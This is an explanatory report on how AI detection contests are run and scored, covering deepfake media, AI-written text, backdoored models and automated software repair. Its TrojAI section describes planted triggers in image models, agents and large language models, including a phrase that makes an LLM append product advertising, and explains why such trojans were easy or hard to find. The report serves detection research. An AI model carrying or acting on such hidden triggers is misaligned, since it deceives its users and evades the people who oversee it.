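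The three teams with the highest combined scores in the open stage of the 2022 Video and Image Processing Cup reached its final. Each could send in one more program on 8 October, a month after the open stage closed. The organisers ran these programs on a third test set of 2,000 real and 2,000 fake images. The fakes came from four generators that neither earlier test had included, with 500 images from each:

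- RelGAN changes chosen attributes of an existing image.
- EG3D is a GAN that models the 3D shape of what it draws.
- Stable Diffusion makes images from text.
- ZITS fills in missing parts of a photograph.

On 16 October, the finalists presented their work at an image processing conference in Bordeaux. Each team gave a 15-minute talk, live or recorded, and answered questions from a technical committee. The table shows the final ranking alongside the accuracies published by University Federico II of Naples and NVIDIA.

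| Team | Test set 2 | Test set 3 | Mistakes, set 3 | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg | 81.74% | 75.52% | 979 | 1 |
| Megatron | 83.00% | 90.60% | 376 | 2 |
| Sherlock | 77.52% | 73.45% | 1,062 | 3 |

FAU won although its detector made 2.6 times as many mistakes as Megatron's on the new images. Cozzolino and colleagues list five judging criteria, each worth one to three points: the novelty of the method, accuracy on the known generators, accuracy on the undisclosed generators of test set 2, a four-page report and the talk. Accuracy on the third test set is not on the list. The five criteria add up to a maximum of 15 points, but the article gives 12, so either that total is wrong or the judges merged or dropped a criterion.

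Cozzolino and colleagues do not report the points each team received. Megatron was the most accurate team on both earlier test sets, so FAU must have scored higher than Megatron overall on novelty, the report and the talk. If the judges gave three, two and one points in order of accuracy on each test set, Megatron had six points for accuracy and FAU had three. FAU would then have needed a lead of at least four points out of a possible six on the other three criteria. It would have needed a smaller lead if the judges gave similar points for similar accuracy.

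Megatron's training data included Stable Diffusion images, so its 90.60% partly reflects performance on a generator it had already seen. This overlap cannot explain its whole lead over FAU, because Megatron made 603 fewer mistakes and the test had only 500 Stable Diffusion images. Even if Megatron had recognised all 500 and FAU none, Megatron would still have made 103 fewer mistakes on the other images.

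For a student contest, it is reasonable to reward a clear report and a good talk. The judges' decision also affected the prize money, since the champion received $5,000 and the runner-up $2,500. But a company that chose the 2022 cup's winning detector would have picked the less accurate of the two.

### Why finalists need a fresh test

Suppose ten teams enter detectors that would all label exactly 80% of images correctly in the long run, and the organisers test them on 1,000 images. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the three highest will average about 81.3%. On another 1,000 images of the same kind, those three detectors will average about 80%. Their average drops because the organisers picked the three luckiest detectors, and luck in one test does not carry over to the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

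Real teams differ in quality, so luck explains only part of a high score. Let q be the variance of true quality across teams and e the variance of the chance error in a score. If both are roughly normally distributed, the best estimate of a team's true quality is

average score + q/(q + e) × (team's score − average score).

The fraction is close to 1 when the differences between teams are much larger than the error, so the leaders' scores should barely fall. When teams are nearly equal, most of a leader's advantage should disappear.

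The formula can be checked against the NTIRE 2026 contest on photographs of faces. Hopf and colleagues list public-test AUCs for 14 teams, from 0.60 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The choice of 1,000 images adds a typical error of about 0.013, so chance accounts for less than 2% of the variance. The public leader, AntInternational, scored 0.117 above the average, so by the formula it should have lost about 0.002 on a fresh test of the same kind. It lost 0.054, and the seven teams that the organisers retested lost 0.038 on average.

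Luck in the choice of images therefore explains very little of the fall, and the private test's greater difficulty fits the pattern of losses better. Regression to the mean should lower the highest scores most, but among the other six teams, the lower a team stood on the public test, the more it lost on the private one.

Teams can also be lucky in the choice of generators, which the formula as applied here leaves out. In the 2022 cup, Megatron led FAU by 1.3 points on test set 2 and by 15.1 points on test set 3. With thousands of images in each test, the choice of images would typically change the gap by only about a point. The rest of the change must come from the new generators, the new mix of real photographs or changes the teams made to their programs before the final. Finalists could submit new programs, so nobody can tell how much of Megatron's gain from 83.00% to 90.60% came from a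 better detector.

A fresh test corrects for luck only if its score counts towards the final ranking. Hopf and colleagues ranked their top seven on the private test alone, so a lucky public score could get a team into that group but could not affect its rank within it. The published criteria for the 2022 final instead gave points for the same two accuracies that had decided who was invited, so a team that had been lucky in the open stage could benefit twice.

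### Ten finalists and a rubric

Finalists do not always face new data. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted a 2026 contest in which programs had to label a face image as real or fake, draw a box around any altered area and describe the visible evidence. In the first test phase, in the second half of May, software scored all three parts (IJCAI 2026 AI Safety Workshop, 2026). It scored the descriptions with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text.

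The ten leading teams advanced to a second phase in June. The organisers scored each team's best first-phase submission against a rubric and combined that score with the leaderboard score. The second phase cannot correct for luck in the first, because the same answers won the teams their places, but it does assess the explanations more closely. Each explanation gets 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the criteria's weights add up to 100.

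| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The label is correct and the explanation supports it | 20 |
| The text names the exact part of the face | 15 |
| The text covers more than one kind of evidence, such as texture and lighting | 15 |
| Every claim rests on something visible in the image | 12 |
| The text and the box refer to the same area | 12 |
| Basic facts about the person, such as age group or glasses, are right | 10 |
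| The text keeps to the face and invents nothing in the background | 8 |
| The language is definite | 8 |

A rubric can catch errors that BERTScore may miss. "The left corner of the mouth is blurred" and "the right corner of the mouth is blurred" differ by only one word, but one of them gives the wrong location.

Three of the criteria, worth 26 points together, cover the person's appearance, keeping to the face, and definite wording. A program could do well on these without being able to detect fakes. The rule on wording discourages phrases such as "possibly" and "may be", but someone deciding whether to reject a customer's photograph would want to know when the evidence is doubtful.

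The rubric also cannot show whether the explanation is the real reason for the label. A program could use one network to classify an image as fake and another to write a plausible explanation about blurred edges afterwards. Judges could give it full marks because the label is correct and the explanation supports it. Winners must publish their code, training procedure and model weights, so other researchers could look for such mismatches after the contest.

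### Finals held after the ranking

The FREUID contest on forged identity documents ended with what IJCAI's *Competitions* (2026) lists as a "Live Showdown & Award Ceremony", on 18–21 August 2026 in Bremen. Despite the name, the schedule left the event no role in choosing the winners, who were due to be announced on 24 July according to Microblink's *Reproducibility package* (2026), or on 10 August according to IJCAI's list. Microblink encouraged the top three teams to attend but did not require it, and offered prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. In a post on 21 July, D'elia named no winner and looked forward to reading the leading teams' reports to learn why their methods worked.

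The invitation was still useful to Microblink before anyone travelled, because only teams whose code passed its checks could receive one. Rerunning a team's code is also a much better test of honesty than a talk, because a team that corrected some answers by hand can still describe its detector fluently.

The DFWild-Cup, a contest in detecting fake faces, relied more on reports and talks. According to its website (DFWild-Cup, 2024), teams had to submit a technical report on their method and a valid set of scores on the validation images before they received the test images. They then had the test images on their own computers from 15 December 2024 until the extended deadline of 27 January 2025, long enough to label them by hand. The organisers used the submitted scores to pick three finalists, who were to present at a signal processing conference in Hyderabad in April 2025. Questions there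 could show whether the students understood their detector, but not whether it had produced every answer.

The SAFE contest on edited images offered far more money than the 2022 cup, whose three prizes totaled $9,000. Boutros and colleagues announced that top performers might be eligible for research grants of up to $250,000 and that invited teams would get travel stipends. Politecnico di Milano, whose team won every task, mentions no grant in its March 2026 announcement.

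A prize rewards a detector that already exists, but a research grant pays for future work, so a sponsor has good reason to hear from a team before awarding a grant. The SAFE organisers had a further reason, because they could not inspect the entrants' models. DeepID heard from its leading teams more simply, by inviting them to present at a workshop and co-author the paper on the results.

Large prizes, like those in DARPA's software security contest, also bring publicity, which may matter to students as much as the money. Finalists in the 2022 cup received free conference registration and invitations to a job fair.

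### Who gets left out

A final gives no new information about the teams that miss it, and the cut-off often falls between teams that are practically tied. In Hopf and colleagues' contest, the seventh team, Hit Virlab, led the eighth, listed as Anonymous, by 0.003 in public AUC, about a fifth of the typical error from the choice of images. Hit Virlab's score then fell more on the private test than any other team's. Anonymous and the teams just below it might have done better, but the organisers tested only the top seven.

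The organisers of the 2022 cup could have avoided this with little extra computing, because they already had working programs from 13 teams. At the contest's limit of 0.72 seconds per image, running all 13 on the 4,000 images of the third test set would have taken at most about ten and a half hours on one machine. They could still have invited only three teams to Bordeaux, but readers could have compared 13 detectors, instead of three, on new generators.

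Travel can also keep teams away. Two of the three finalists in 2022 came from Bangladesh and had 36 days between the announcement of the finalists and the final in France. The organisers made the event hybrid so that teams with visa problems could take part. But they paid travel costs for at most three students from each team, and Sherlock had six.

The SAFE contest on edited images left much less time. Under the tentative schedule of its host workshop, SynRDinBAS, the evaluation ended on 27 February 2026 and the results session fell between 6 and 10 March, in the United States. A team that waited for its result before applying for a visa would have had little chance of getting there.

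Recorded talks let such teams take part, but they are hard to compare with live ones because a team can re-record until it makes no mistakes. If the talk is scored, organisers could ask every finalist for a recording and question them all by video call.

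## Do the same rules work for tools that do not inspect images, audio or video?

Organisers of contests in other fields also hide test material, run entrants' code and limit computing power, but the hidden material differs. In a text contest, it can be a language model or a way of disguising the model's style. Contests for tools that look for backdoors need whole AI models with secret triggers, and contests for tools that repair software need flaws that nobody has reported.

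### AI-written text

PAN, a research group that runs yearly contests in text forensics, started its Voight-Kampff task in 2024. In the first edition, programs received two texts and had to pick the one a human wrote. This proved too easy, so in 2025 programs received a single text and returned a number between 0 and 1.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers made the 2025 texts. They collected news articles, passages from 19th-century novels, and essays by volunteers, some of whom had tried to hide their writing style. GPT-4o summarised the novels and essays, and 14 language models, instructed to imitate the original style, wrote new versions from the summaries.

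The held-out generators were two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-mini, whose texts appeared only in the test. The organisers also disguised some AI texts by prompting a model to use an unusual style or word order, or by running its output through a paraphrasing program. Teams in a partner contest, ELOQUENT, supplied more texts meant to fool the detectors, much as generator teams do in NIST's image evaluation.

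Entrants submitted containers, and the organisers ran them on a platform called TIRA. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the rules for the next edition, requires programs to run without contact with the outside world and mentions no limit on time or memory. It also requires programs to judge each text independently of the others. Because each program receives all the test texts in one file, the organisers must partly trust entrants to follow this rule.

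Unlike most media contests, the task lets a program decline to answer by returning exactly 0.5. One of the five ranking measures gives a declined text the program's average accuracy on the rest, so declining lowers that measure less than a wrong answer does. Another counts a declined text as a missed AI text. The final score averages the five measures over 11 groups of test texts. The table shows some of the 2025 results.

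| Entry | Final score | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko (1st of 24) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Valdez-Valenzuela (2nd) | 0.929 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Liu and colleagues (3rd) | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Baseline: word-frequency classifier | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Huang and colleagues (21st) | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Baseline: Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

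Bevendorff and colleagues count eight teams above the strongest baseline, a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The eighth team's figures match the baseline's in every column, so it probably submitted the same program. Only seven teams improved on the baseline.

Huang and colleagues' program flagged every human text as AI-written and still scored higher than Binoculars, an established detector. Its AUC of 0.864 shows that it ranked texts fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. This barely lowered its score because about 70% of the test texts were AI-written.

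#### New models and disguised texts

The organisers held back o1 because, in their earlier experiments, detectors trained on other models had been much worse at recognising it. In the contest, o1 caused no particular difficulty, even for the word-frequency baseline, the same detector used in those experiments. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that 300 texts may have been too few, or that training on GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, may have helped. If GPT-4.5 did help, then o1, like several held-out generators in the NTIRE contest, had a close relative in the training data.

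Disguising the text caused more trouble. Paraphrasing and prompts for a childlike style were the most effective disguises. Both worked better against the ten leading detectors than against the whole field, which suggests that the leaders had fitted the training texts too closely. However, the paraphraser often produced broken text with long runs of spaces and punctuation, so many of the paraphrases that evaded detection would not fool a reader.

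ELOQUENT had 49 registered participants, but only five teams submitted anything. The detectors missed between 8% and 63% of the AI texts, depending on the method the team used. The two most successful methods involved translation.

Macko's detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, but none of the other disguises affected it. Macko retrained a language model with 14 billion parameters on partly disguised texts, then chose the final version by its performance on 2,000 texts in seven languages from 18 other collections. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute the result to the disguised training texts and the outside data. The model's size may also have helped, but a single entry is not enough to separate the effects of the three.

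The baselines give a rough measure of transfer. The word-frequency classifier's score fell from 0.978 on the validation texts to 0.922 on the test. The score for Binoculars, which needs no training on examples, fell only from 0.877 to 0.863. The comparison probably overstates the classifier's loss, because the organisers built it partly from the validation texts.

Detectors also struggled with unfamiliar human writing. On ELOQUENT's 22 human texts, the average false alarm rate was 15%. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of these errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two of 22 texts can produce a false alarm rate of at most 9%, so the detectors must have flagged others too.

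In a second task, programs had to sort texts into six kinds of human and AI collaboration, such as human writing that a machine had polished. The best of 21 detectors reached an F1 of 0.65, against 0.48 for the baseline. The 0.989 on the simpler question is therefore of little use to a company that needs to know how much of a text came from AI.

For 2026, PAN promised new models and undisclosed ways of disguising text, but kept the texts in the same domain. Its task page was written before the 7 May deadline and does not include entrants' results.

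### Backdoored models

NIST's contest for backdoor detectors is part of TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Each test item is an entire AI model. IARPA says the aim is software that can detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, before anyone deploys a model.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, lists 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. IARPA had research groups under contract to build detectors and also opened the leaderboard to outsiders, but fewer outsiders took part than it had hoped.

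#### What changed from round to round

The organisers trained or altered every model themselves, so no entrant could have collected the test models in advance, and the organisers could decide exactly what was new in each round.

| Round | Kind of model | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
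| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | The same | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| December 2022 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent through a simple game world | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | Large language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | none |

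The test set served as the public split and the holdout set as the private one. The organisers reduced the number of training models to push entrants towards methods that need few examples.

The first triggers were coloured shapes in an image. Some later ones worked only on certain objects, in certain places or in certain colours, and others covered the whole image like a photo filter. In text, the trigger was a word or phrase, and in the game worlds it was a pattern in the agent's surroundings. In the last language-model rounds, a phrase could make the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

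Like makers of fake images, the organisers sometimes left giveaways. In the April 2024 round, they had trained language models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. The models had seen the phrase so often that they completed it after its first word, which made the trojans easy to find. If the organisers retrained copies of a public model, entrants could also compare each copy with the original and look for odd changes, so the organisers trained models from scratch where they could.

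Whether a model contains a trojan is also less clear than whether an image is synthetic. A model can learn a bad shortcut without anyone planting it, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker may be able to exploit the shortcut like a trojan. If a detector flags such a model, this counts as a false alarm, even though the detector has found a real weakness.

#### How the containers ran

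Each container had one GPU, at first with 32 GB of memory and later with 40 GB. A team could submit about every 12 hours, and could use a separate server with a few models to check that its container worked. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models, so that others could use it after the round.

NIST first ranked entries by log loss, with a target of about 0.345, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. Teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, for example by avoiding extreme values, which log loss penalises heavily when they are wrong. The organisers eventually switched to AUC, which avoids this problem.

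#### How detectors did on other rounds

NIST ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three rounds. The table summarises how Reese and colleagues describe the leading teams.

| Detectors from | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | slight transfer | poor |
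| August 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | good | slight transfer | slight transfer |
| December 2020 | ARM-UCSD | poor | good | poor |
| December 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | slight transfer | good | slight transfer |
| December 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | good | poor |
| February 2021 | TrinitySRITrojAI | poor | poor | good |
| February 2021 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | fair | good |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' good results on other rounds all came from running a newer detector on older models. By then, NIST had released training models from the older rounds, so the team could have learned from them. None of these detectors did well on a later round, although all three rounds had the same task and the same kind of model. Reese and colleagues still count the team's growing breadth as a success for the programme.

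The programme also checked whether teams had tuned their detectors to the leaderboard. In the February 2021 round, many detectors did better on the training models than on the test models, which is ordinary overfitting. They did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, even though teams had seen scores only for the test models. Teams therefore seem to have learned little they could exploit from submitting every 12 hours.

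Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on image models often fail on language models, and that teams had to adapt their methods heavily for each new domain. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights were fast and worked best on small models. Methods that search for the trigger itself needed more computation but scaled better to larger models. They consider detection unsolved for today's large language models, because too many phrases and ideas could serve as triggers.

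### Software flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that automatically find and patch flaws in real open-source programs. The semi-final in August 2024 selected seven of 42 teams for the final a year later. According to DARPA (2024), the semi-finalists' systems found 22 different planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one genuine bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program. Teams could compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems publicly.

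*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) and the organisers' records describe the final, which lasted about 143 hours and set 53 tasks, of which 48 counted. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to one. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching software, explains that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them.

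Three unscored rounds came before the scored one, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winners' account of their system. The unscored rounds served the same purpose as the practice tasks in media contests, and the organisers also used them to find faults in their own infrastructure.

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to keep them unseen, modelling them on old, known ones. A test built from published flaws could have measured what a language model remembered from its training. But the programs were public, and five teams collected sample inputs for this kind of software before the final.

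#### Scoring

| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from a code-scanning tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the findings on one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflect how much of a developer's time each item saves or wastes. An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers also reduced a team's total for each task according to the share of its submissions that were correct. Zhang and colleagues give a 6% cut at 50% accuracy and a 13% cut at 40%. These figures fit the multiplier

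1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of correct submissions. At r = 0.5, the cut is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and at r = 0.9 it is only 0.01%. A team could therefore make a few mistakes almost for free but paid heavily for guessing.

In the semi-final, a patch counted only if the same system had first proved that the flaw existed, which hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

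| Team | Points | Spent | Correct patches, share of those submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 33% |

Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of the accuracy rule. Without it, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. The spending limits mattered less, since no team used up either budget.

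#### What the systems found, and at what cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced Team Atlanta as the winner. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones. Their number of planted flaws is probably smaller because they leave out the five tasks that did not count. DARPA's count of real flaws may have been incomplete, since the agency was still reporting them to the programs' developers at the time.

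In the semi-final, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws, according to The Record (2025). The rise to 77% does not measure how well any system transferred to new flaws, because the teams had newer language models, different tasks and a year to improve.

DARPA puts the cost of each successful task (a proof, patch, verdict or bundle) at about $152, which implies roughly 2,400 successes from total spending of $359,000. Zhang and colleagues' figures show only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, which would cost about $830 each. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 each, though the total includes seven teams' overlapping work on the same flaws. None of these figures includes the cost of the two years that teams spent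 building their systems.

#### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains most of the differences in score. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout the final. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, possibly because Wireshark, a network analysis program, filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. A low score is therefore a poor measure of how well a system can find flaws.

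To learn how hard the flaws were to find and fix, the researchers ran some ordinary tools on all 63 under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 flaws without any language model. Two simple AI coding agents, given the proof of each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

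Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs expected inputs with a more complicated structure. The finalists' systems did better where a language model could read the code and work out what kind of input it needed. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

The real flaws, which no organiser had designed, are the best evidence that the systems work outside the test. All seven systems found at least one, and together they found real flaws in ten projects. But nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so no success rate can be calculated to compare with the 77%. The language models the systems used are also old by now. Zhang and colleagues describe striking progress in finding and repairing flaws by early 2026, so a system built today would probably do better on the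 same tasks.

### How "unseen" and the cost of a test item compare

| Field | What organisers hold back | What one more test item takes | How organisers know the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | The output of chosen generators | One run of a generator | They made the fake |
| Text | The output of chosen language models, and disguises | One run of a language model | They made the text, but people and AI often write together |
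| Backdoored models | Models with secret triggers | 5 to 10 GPU-hours for a simple image model | They planted the trigger, but a clean model may have a similar weakness |
| Software flaws | Flaws written by hand | An expert's time | They planted the flaw, but people have to check the patches |

"Unseen" is easiest to define when each item comes from a generator with a name and a release date, as in media and text, though organisers can rarely be sure that entrants have not trained on that generator or a related one. With backdoored models, organisers can be sure that entrants have not trained on the test models, because they make every model themselves. But it is hard to say how new a test model is, because its task, design, training method and trigger can all vary. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and they had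 about 300 models to analyse.

Software flaws are the hardest case because a new flaw can be of a familiar type. Five of the planted flaws were the same mistake at different places in one large function, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed them all together. The 63 flaws came from 17 programs, and 28 of them were in just three programs. They therefore provide fewer than 63 independent observations, just as clips from one video generator are not fully independent.

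Computing time limits the size of a test. At five to 10 GPU-hours each, the 1,200 models in TrojAI's first round would have taken 250 to 500 days on a single A100. The organisers also made more than 28,000 models that they did not use, because the models were not accurate enough or were surplus. By April 2024, when the test used large language models, it had only 12 of them. A detector that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 12 percentage points on 12 models, compared with 0.6 points on 5,000 images.

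Checking the answers is also slow for software. Between 38% and 46% of the simple agents' patches passed every automatic test, but two experts who read them found them wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Reviewing one agent's patches took about a week of work. *PatchIsland* reports that in the contest itself, the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the final. A media contest, by contrast, can score thousands of answers in seconds, so it can give entrants daily feedback.

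## Does a good competition result predict performance in use?

Most media contests test detectors on roughly as many fakes as real items. On a social network, nearly everything people upload is real, so a detector that does well in a contest can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

### What happens when fakes are rare

GRIP-UNINA's winning entry in the SAFE video contest caught 84% of the fakes and passed 88% of the real clips. If a platform ran it on 100,000 clips, of which 100 were fake, it would flag 84 fakes and 11,988 real clips at those rates, so only 0.7% of its flags would be right. In the contest, which had 1,300 fakes and 1,064 real clips, about 90% of its flags were right.

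Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of items that are fake, t is the share of fakes caught and f is the share of real items wrongly flagged. The table applies this to the contest's unaltered clips and to those the organisers had compressed, blurred or otherwise processed.

| Detector and material | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right, 1 clip in 1,000 fake | Flags that are right, half fake |
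|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA, unaltered | 84% | 12% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GRIP-UNINA, processed | 66% | 18% | 0.4% | 79% |
| ISPL-Realynx, processed | 82% | 41% | 0.2% | 67% |

The last column is closer to the situation of a fact-checker, who mostly receives clips that somebody already doubts. A detector that helps a fact-checker could still be useless for scanning a whole platform.

If one clip in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 84% of fakes can wrongly flag at most 0.084% of real clips (about one in 1,200) for half its flags to be right. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no detector in the contest could work at a false alarm rate below 1%. At a 1% false alarm rate, even a detector that caught every fake would be right in only 9% of its flags.

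A contest with 1,064 real clips is too small to confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.084%. If a detector's actual false alarm rate is f, its chance of raising no false alarms on n real clips is about e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when nf is about 3. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 1,064 clips could therefore still have a rate of 0.28%. Organisers would need about 3,600 real clips, with no false alarms on any of them, to support a rate of 0.084%.

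The platform could ask people to check the flagged clips, but they would have to check about 12,000 for every 100,000 uploads, and most people are poor at it. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

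Some scoring rules reward false alarms. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, a contest ranked detectors of fake faces by how evenly they treated six groups defined by gender and skin tone. According to EIN Presswire's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores by calling every image fake, so their detectors wrongly flagged every real face in all six groups. The problem the contest addressed is still serious, because earlier studies had found more false alarms on darker-skinned faces.

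### Fakes that people had already shared

Organisers usually make their own fakes, but for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected items that people came across in 2024 and suspected were fake. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used, and others came from posts that X users had flagged. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

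Seven people labelled the items. They searched for the original source, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lip movements that did not match the voice. They excluded items they could not classify, as well as images and videos without realistic faces. The team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them, but few of the disagreements were over whether an item was real or fake. Chandra and colleagues therefore think a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy.

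They ran three freely available detectors for each medium without retraining them, and also ran 22 commercial models from seven organisations. The table shows the average AUC of the three freely available detectors for each medium.

| Medium | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
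| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the open detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the AUCs they list for video imply a fall of 41%. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the detectors lost nearly all their ability in every medium.

The audio results come closest to comparing performance in a contest with performance in use. All three open audio detectors had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the test set of the 2019 ASVspoof contest, but between 0.43 and 0.58 on the speech from 2024. The contest's fakes were five years old by then, and the detectors had not been adapted to newer ones. Chandra and colleagues also cut the recordings into four-second pieces, some of them silent, and detectors did much worse on the silent ones.

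People tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, which makes the test harder than a random sample of fakes, but leaving out the items that the labellers could not settle makes it easier. Some audio labels also depended partly on the verdicts of commercial detectors, which probably inflates the score for commercial audio detectors.

The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of real images. That rate is far lower than the SAFE video entries' rates, but if 100 of 100,000 images were fake, the detector would still flag about 1,100 real images and 71 fakes.

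The open video and audio detectors improved a great deal when Chandra and colleagues retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT, a video detector, rose from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82, and its accuracy of 75% was close to the best commercial figure. Chandra and colleagues suggest that vendors' advantage may come mainly from their training data. But the retrained detectors were tested on fakes from the same year and the same sources as their new training data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect next year's fakes.

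### Field tests from 2026

The winning detectors in the NTIRE 2026 contest on AI-generated images had AUCs above 0.99 on unaltered images and about 0.97 on transformed ones. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them, without retraining, on 10,000 images from the contest's data. None had an AUC above 0.624, and none caught more than 3.8% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%. The contest entrants had trained on this kind of material and these detectors had not, so the contest's scores measure how well detectors built for its images perform, not how well the tools that a user could already download do.

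Von Stryk and Keuper also tested the detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. When they set each detector's threshold where its two error rates were equal on fakes from older GANs, several detectors flagged 11% or less of the phone photographs as fake. When they set the thresholds the same way on the NTIRE images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. UnivFD's rate rose from 0.2% to 39.1%.

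Much of this rise would happen with any photographs. A detector that cannot tell the NTIRE fakes from real images will flag about half of the real images in that set at its equal-error threshold. Only rates well above half suggest a problem specific to phone photographs. The test also does not cover the heavy AI processing in current phones, because only 212 of the 935,399 photographs in the pool the researchers sampled came from models released in 2021 or later.

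Commercial detectors are harder to compare because Chandra and colleagues' contracts barred them from saying which company had which score. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) names the vendors. It applies a threshold of 0.5 to every detector and uses 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult, including face swaps, stills from AI video and phone photographs with small AI edits.

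| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images flagged, of 21 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 | 0.70 |
| ntire2026_deepfake (open) | 54% | 4 | 0.75 |

TruthScan and Hive generally gave fakes higher scores than real images, but they missed most fakes at a threshold of 0.5, so a lower threshold would have helped them. The test included only 21 real images, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to 13%. The test is therefore too small to show which of these products a platform could safely use.

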